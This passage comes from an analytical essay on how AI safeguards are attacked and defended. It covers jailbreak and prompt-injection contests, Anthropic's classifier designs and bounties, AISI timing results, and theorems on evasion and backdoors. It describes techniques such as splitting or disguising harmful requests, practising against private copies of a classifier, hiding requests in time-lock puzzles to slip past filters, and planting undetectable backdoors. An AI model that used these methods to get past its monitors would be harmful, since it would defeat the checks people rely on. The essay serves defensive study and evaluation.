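The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran only once. The best contestant succeeded in 75% of the 29 scenarios, and the search did better than the other two people who attempted them all. Still, the contestants needed fewer attempts. With image classifiers, simple programs had beaten defences far more reliably than people could. Gradients are less useful for text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and replacing one word can change the model's behaviour unpredictably.

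Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. MELON made no such difference on one version of GPT-5. A 0.4% success rate didn't protect the agent in a contest where people could keep trying, but it might protect a service that detects the failed attempts.

### Fixed tests of newer models

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on its first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% when it had 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies. The defending model treated each round as a new conversation, so it couldn't detect repeated attempts.

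Some of this increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Weaknesses also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but in one scenario the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. For an attacker who can choose the scenario, the highest success rate matters more than the average.

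AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested automated jailbreaks with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of obscuring a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised the request after each refusal.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed tests of a classifier-based safeguard. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trained it:

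1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not discuss. It might allow questions about common medicines and forbid questions about purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
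4. Two classifiers train on the results, together with a large collection of harmless text. One reads the user's input and the other reads the model's output.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the questions in a subject. If making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, he has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial jailbreaks give an untrained person much less help. They note that the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The odds also depend on whether the attacker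 can try again after a poor answer. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the test focused on universal jailbreaks, because a partial one would still show a worrying gap.

### Bounties and a public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, working an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They knew the system's general design, though not its weights, and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gave.

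Many of the better reports relied on weaknesses in the grading. Some used a milder question whose answer overlapped with the answer to the forbidden one, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer.

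The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the attacks in this test came from a prepared set, so the result was weaker evidence than the contest.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

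Anthropic points out two ways in which the public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have retrained them and investigated people who kept triggering them. The challenge therefore tested a fixed defence, which participants broke in about a week.

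### What the 2026 version changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first design. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier checked answers without the user's request, so it sometimes couldn't interpret a disguised one.

These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74% right normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. This puts some limit on how elaborate a disguise can be, much as malware has to keep working after its author changes it. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

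Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by checking all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better one.

In the final version, the check that uses little compute is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already produced while writing its answer. For one model of moderate size, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

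Training the probe is difficult because a harmful answer may begin with harmless sentences. If another answer has the same beginning and stays harmless, ordinary training pushes the probe towards an estimate of 50% for that beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position t in an exchange the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the sum runs over all positions s. With τ = 1, scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, training then concentrates on the part that looks harmful and mostly ignores the beginning. In a harmless one, it concentrates on the worst false alarm.

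If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone.

The table compares four versions. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got more than five of the eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

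| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the final version at about 1% of what the language model itself uses. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. Relative to the first design in the table, they fell by about a third.

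The evidence for greater robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version that lacked a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

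### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

The time experts needed to defeat the safeguards increased sharply for some systems. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. The experts defeated the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The later model took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

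Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI needed 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't much harder to attack, and AISI attributes the differences in protection mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

Results from 2026 are similar. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

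Attacks can also be measured by their cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Costs for the four models tested differed more than a hundredfold. The security company Penligent reports that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

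Even a delay of a few hours can be useful if the company responds before many people use the attack. AISI also argues that a delay gives society time to prepare for a new capability before it becomes cheap and widely available.

### Retraining after a few attacks

No filter of this kind can be perfect, so a company may do better to repair its safeguards quickly. In *rapid response*, the company retrains a safeguard after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. It has a language model write many variations of the examples, then trains its classifier on the variations together with harmless requests.

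*Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach on a benchmark of known jailbreaks. The approach substantially reduced the success of both the example attacks and new variations on them, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Training on extra variations was important because a classifier trained on only a few examples may not recognise a slightly different version. A company that retrains often also has to keep small increases in refusals from adding up.

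This is the method that owners of spam filters use, but with less labelled data. It has the same weakness, because the company has to notice an attack before it can respond. When a jailbreak succeeds, the classifier has already missed it, and the company can't take back the model's answer.

Monitoring helps because attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. A company can read the conversations of users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and find a new attack before it works or soon afterwards. It can also pay people to report jailbreaks, or collect those that circulate online.

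Account bans and query limits make it harder for an attacker to keep trying after each failure. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, as in the MELON challenge, and the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts. The attacker then has about a 4% chance of success with each account and needs about 25 accounts on average. If accounts are free, this is only a nuisance. If each one requires a phone number and a payment card, that requirement may stop the attacker, or the company may notice that the same person controls the accounts. Bans can affect innocent users, such as a chemist whose work often triggers the classifier, so they also require a low false positive rate.

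### Testing in private

All of this depends on the attacker having to test his ideas on a service that the company monitors. If he can run a copy of the safeguard on his own computer, he can fail thousands of times unnoticed, use the copy's gradients to refine the attack, and send the real service only a finished version that its classifier accepts.

Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are public, so anyone can get a copy and attack it in the same way. The researchers' search also used the classifiers' confidence scores, which a company doesn't have to reveal. An attacker without a copy can practise on a similar classifier, but an attack that works there may fail against the real one. For prompt injection, the attacker can often open an account and test the attack on an agent like the victim's, without the victim seeing the tests, though the company may see them.

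Keeping the classifier private therefore helps the company, even though a private classifier isn't a proper key. Sharma and colleagues omitted some details of their system for security reasons. The secrecy won't last if attackers can query the system freely, but each query also gives the company a chance to learn about them.

Companies that release a model's weights give up this advantage. Users can switch off any separate classifier and undo the model's refusal training with little effort, and the company can't monitor them or fix copies they have already downloaded. Davies reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills, but it's unclear how well this works in practice.

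## Theorems on when hiding can hold

Tests can show that a safeguard fails, but they can't show that no opponent will ever beat it or that nobody could build a better one. Some theorems settle such questions for every opponent of a stated kind. Their usefulness depends on whether real opponents and systems satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

### Who commits first

Michael Brückner and colleagues modelled a classifier and an evader as players in a game, which Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, restate and extend. The learner picks the classifier's weights w, the evader picks the altered inputs x, and each tries to keep a cost low:

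c_learner(w, x) = ρ_l·Ω_l(w) + Σ ℓ_l(w·xᵢ, yᵢ)

c_evader(w, x) = ρ_e·Ω_e(x) + Σ ℓ_e(w·xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the true class of input i, and ℓ is the player's loss from the classifier's score on that input. Ω_e is a penalty for altering the inputs, Ω_l is a penalty on the classifier's weights, and each ρ sets how much its penalty counts. The two players' losses needn't be opposites. A spammer, for instance, doesn't care how much legitimate mail the filter flags.

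In a Nash equilibrium (w*, x*), w* minimizes the learner's loss given x*, and x* minimizes the evader's loss given w*. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. If x(w) is the evader's best response to w, the learner chooses w to minimise c_learner(w, x(w)). Brückner and Tobias Scheffer applied this idea to classifiers in *Stackelberg games for adversarial prediction problems* (2011). The Stackelberg game is the closer model of fixed concealment, because anyone who publishes a method and never changes it has committed first.

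An equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice may not exist. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium if both players' costs vary continuously and each player's cost is quasi-convex in that player's own strategy, meaning that no strategy between two others has a higher cost than both. They need stronger conditions to prove that there is only one equilibrium. If there are several, the learner may prepare for one while the evader plays another.

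### What randomising buys

Suppose a filter has time to check only one feature per message. Checking feature A catches 90% of undisguised spam, and checking feature B catches 60%. The spammer can disguise one of the two features. The table gives the share of spam the filter catches.

| | Spammer disguises A | Spammer disguises B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks A | 0 | 0.9 |
| Filter checks B | 0.6 | 0 |

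A filter that always checks the same feature catches nothing if the spammer knows which feature it checks. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the filter checks A, the spammer disguises A, so the filter would do better to check B. The spammer would then switch to disguising B.

Suppose the filter checks A with probability p and B otherwise. It catches 0.6(1 − p) of the spam if the spammer disguises A, and 0.9p if he disguises B. These are equal at p = 0.4, where the filter catches 0.36 whichever feature he disguises. At p = 0.5 he would disguise A, and the filter would catch only 0.30. The filter should check the better feature less often, because the spammer has more reason to disguise it.

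The owner can publish the 0.4 without losing anything, because only the draw for each message has to stay unpredictable. The draws work like a key that changes with every message.

The 36% catch rate is an average over messages, so it does little to stop a spammer who needs only one success. If he sends five messages, he has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.36⁵). But if the owner closes his account at the first blocked message, he has only an 11% chance of getting all five through (0.64⁵). Randomising is worthwhile here only because the filter can't run both checks. If it could, it would catch at least 60%, though it would probably also flag more legitimate mail.

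### Randomising between two classifiers

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) first proves that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier that its owner could efficiently learn. The attacker collects inputs with the classifier's answers and runs the same kind of learning algorithm on them. This is no harder than the owner's task, because the attacker knows that some classifier of that kind fits the answers perfectly.

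Switching at random between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the owner uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share

Δ·min(p, 1 − p).

For Δ = 0.1 this is at most 5%, when p is one half.

The best value of p depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input to fool one of the classifiers and succeeds if the owner uses that one. If the owner uses the other, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The owner's best choice is then to use each classifier half the time, even if one is much more accurate, because the attacker always finds an input that the targeted classifier gets wrong. In the game with features A and B, the best odds were uneven because the two checks caught different shares of spam.

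Even with the best choice of p, a targeted attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack works at least 95% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often, which makes randomising less useful. In an experiment on the Enron emails, the advantage of randomising faded as the owner trained both classifiers on more data. Randomising has no effect on an attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers.

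An indiscriminate attack changes a broad range of inputs without aiming at particular errors. The damage depends little on which classifier the owner uses, so the owner should usually stick to the more accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which is aimed at chosen people, closer to a targeted one.

### An evader who copies ordinary users

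Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any classifier at all and any random mixture of them. An attacker who chooses behaviour v receives

R(v) − c_d if the defender detects him, and R(v) if not.

R(v) is the reward from the attack and c_d is the cost of detection. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

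The defender provably needs only classifiers that flag every behaviour worth at least a randomly chosen threshold to the attacker. Suppose three behaviours would gain the attacker 4, 6 and 9, and he loses 10 if detected. The defender can set the threshold at 6 with probability 0.2, set it at 9 with probability 0.3, and otherwise flag nothing. The chances of detection are then 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so each behaviour leaves the attacker with 4 on average, and he gains nothing by switching.

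The attacker's best disguise is to copy ordinary users, but only in the behaviours that pay best. Where detection is uncertain, he chooses v with probability

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p)·(c_fa/c_d)·P_N(v),

where p is the chance that a given user is an attacker, c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and P_N(v) is how often ordinary users do v. If they do the behaviour worth 6 twice as often as the one worth 9, so does he. If he used either more often than the formula allows, flagging it every time would be worth the false alarms.

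Like perfectly secure steganography, this disguise stays the same and still works against an opponent who knows it completely. But the defender continues to catch some of the attacks.

In the model, the attacker keeps his reward even when the defender catches him. This is realistic for a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues say that it doesn't fit spam, since a blocked message earns nothing. Both players also have to know all the costs and how ordinary users behave, and they play only once.

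### Detecting an attack is about as hard as resisting it

Many designers of image classifiers have tried to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly, because detection seems easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that it isn't much easier, unless classification is hard because of the computing time it takes.

Take a classifier that may also reject a picture. It is a robust detector at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered picture within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr turns it into an ordinary classifier that never rejects:

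1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search for any picture within ε/2 that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. The search in the second step always finds a picture the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most ε/2 from the altered one and so at most ε from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so it labels any picture it accepts there "cat". The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2.

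Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and it needs no cryptographic assumptions. But the search is far too slow to run in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task that has no fast classifier. Tramèr argues that this gap probably matters little, since nobody has found a way to make classifiers more robust by letting them run longer. A shortage of training data seems to be the greater obstacle, and his construction needs no additional data.

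He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector reportedly had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of ℓ2 size 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best existing classifier had 30%. Another team reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Most of the designers hadn't tried adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

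By contrast, mathematically proven results fit the theorem well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

The same check works on new claims. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench was 75.28% accurate at 8/255 in July 2026, so anyone who reports a detector with 85% accuracy at 16/255 is implicitly claiming a large advance in classification too. The theorem is less relevant to spam or malware, whose authors don't have to stay within a set distance. It also doesn't cover stickers on objects, because the usual measure of a sticker's size isn't the kind of distance the theorem requires.

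### Hiding how a program works

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve black-box obfuscation for every program. An obfuscated program of this kind must behave exactly like the original, and anyone who holds its code must learn no more than they could by running it. Obfuscating a classifier this way would let a defender publish its code without revealing how it works.

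Their proof uses two programs with a secret password a and a secret reply b:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Barak and colleagues started with two programs, C and D. C outputs a secret value b when given the password a, and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C will almost never guess the password, so he can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. But if he has C's code, he can give it to D, which outputs 1 for C and 0 for the program that always outputs 0. Obfuscating C doesn't help, because the obfuscated version must still output b when D runs it on a. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no one can obfuscate.

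The theorem rules out a general tool that could obfuscate every classifier. It doesn't show that any particular classifier is impossible to obfuscate, and nobody would use the program in its proof as a spam filter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Barak and colleagues also found unobfuscatable examples among shallow circuits whose parts add up inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as simple neural networks do.

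A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible under standard assumptions. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, such as a weight that anyone could work out from the answers.

Even perfect obfuscation would do little to prevent evasion. An attacker with the obfuscated classifier could still query it in private as often as he liked, and Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only the answers to such queries to evade the filter. Vorobeychik and Li's theorem also implies that the attacker could train a close copy of the classifier.

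### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

A secret can be much safer when the party keeping it also trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor, so that anyone with the key can get a loan by making a small change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

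One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and the last digits of other parts as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise it behaves normally.

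The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on that assumption. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help the bank make a new one. But an expert who reads the classifier's code may notice that it contains a signature check.

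A second construction withstands even that inspection, but only for a simple kind of network. The network computes many cosines of the input using random weights, then adds them up using weights learned from data. The company trains it honestly but draws the "random" weights so that they share a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the network's answer.

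Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the backdoored weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. This holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. But the key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees a loan application before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to recover it.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer. Modern networks have many layers and adjust all their weights during training, and it's an open question whether a backdoor of this second kind would survive such training. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which allows the signature backdoor to survive further training.

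An owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Randomised smoothing, for example, cancels any change to the input that is small compared with the noise it adds. But if the company training the model knows how much noise the owner will add, it can design the backdoor to need larger changes. The owner could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this doesn't help if the company designs the training.

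An attacker who can only contribute training data has much less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the model.

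In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. Both sides succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and did no better than chance when it was designed to be hard to learn. However, the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be hard to find.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

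Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study the filters that companies put around language models. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. In one such puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a number N. If N is 77, ten squarings give 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can work out from this that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps. The exponent after ten squarings is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use an N so large that nobody else can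 find its factors, and enough squarings to take as long as the maker wants.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random bits.
2. He generates an innocent-looking prompt with an ordinary text generator, but uses those bits in place of its random choices.
3. The filter sees a prompt that it can't tell from innocent ones unless it solves the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
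4. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough to carry the bits. If the model also shares a secret key with the attacker, the result also covers slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist.

A filter might rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, which could destroy the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if some watermark survives the same kinds of rewriting. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed several text watermarks by making many small changes, so Ball and colleagues' result may not cover a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly.

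Filtering the model's answers isn't always possible either. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter takes more computing time than the model. But they point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem and repeats this point. The result is therefore more relevant to a business plan with a concealed harmful effect than to instructions for making a weapon.

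Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, but they prove only that such a filter fails for some models, including one built to look for puzzles in its prompts and solve them. They accept that this model may be contrived, but reply that attacks that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

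Real jailbreaks exploit a milder version of the same gap when they use a code that the model can read but a small filter can't. Anthropic's linear probe partly avoids the problem because it uses the model's internal activations, and the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering, its activations may reveal the request. The theorem doesn't establish whether a probe can recognise it reliably.
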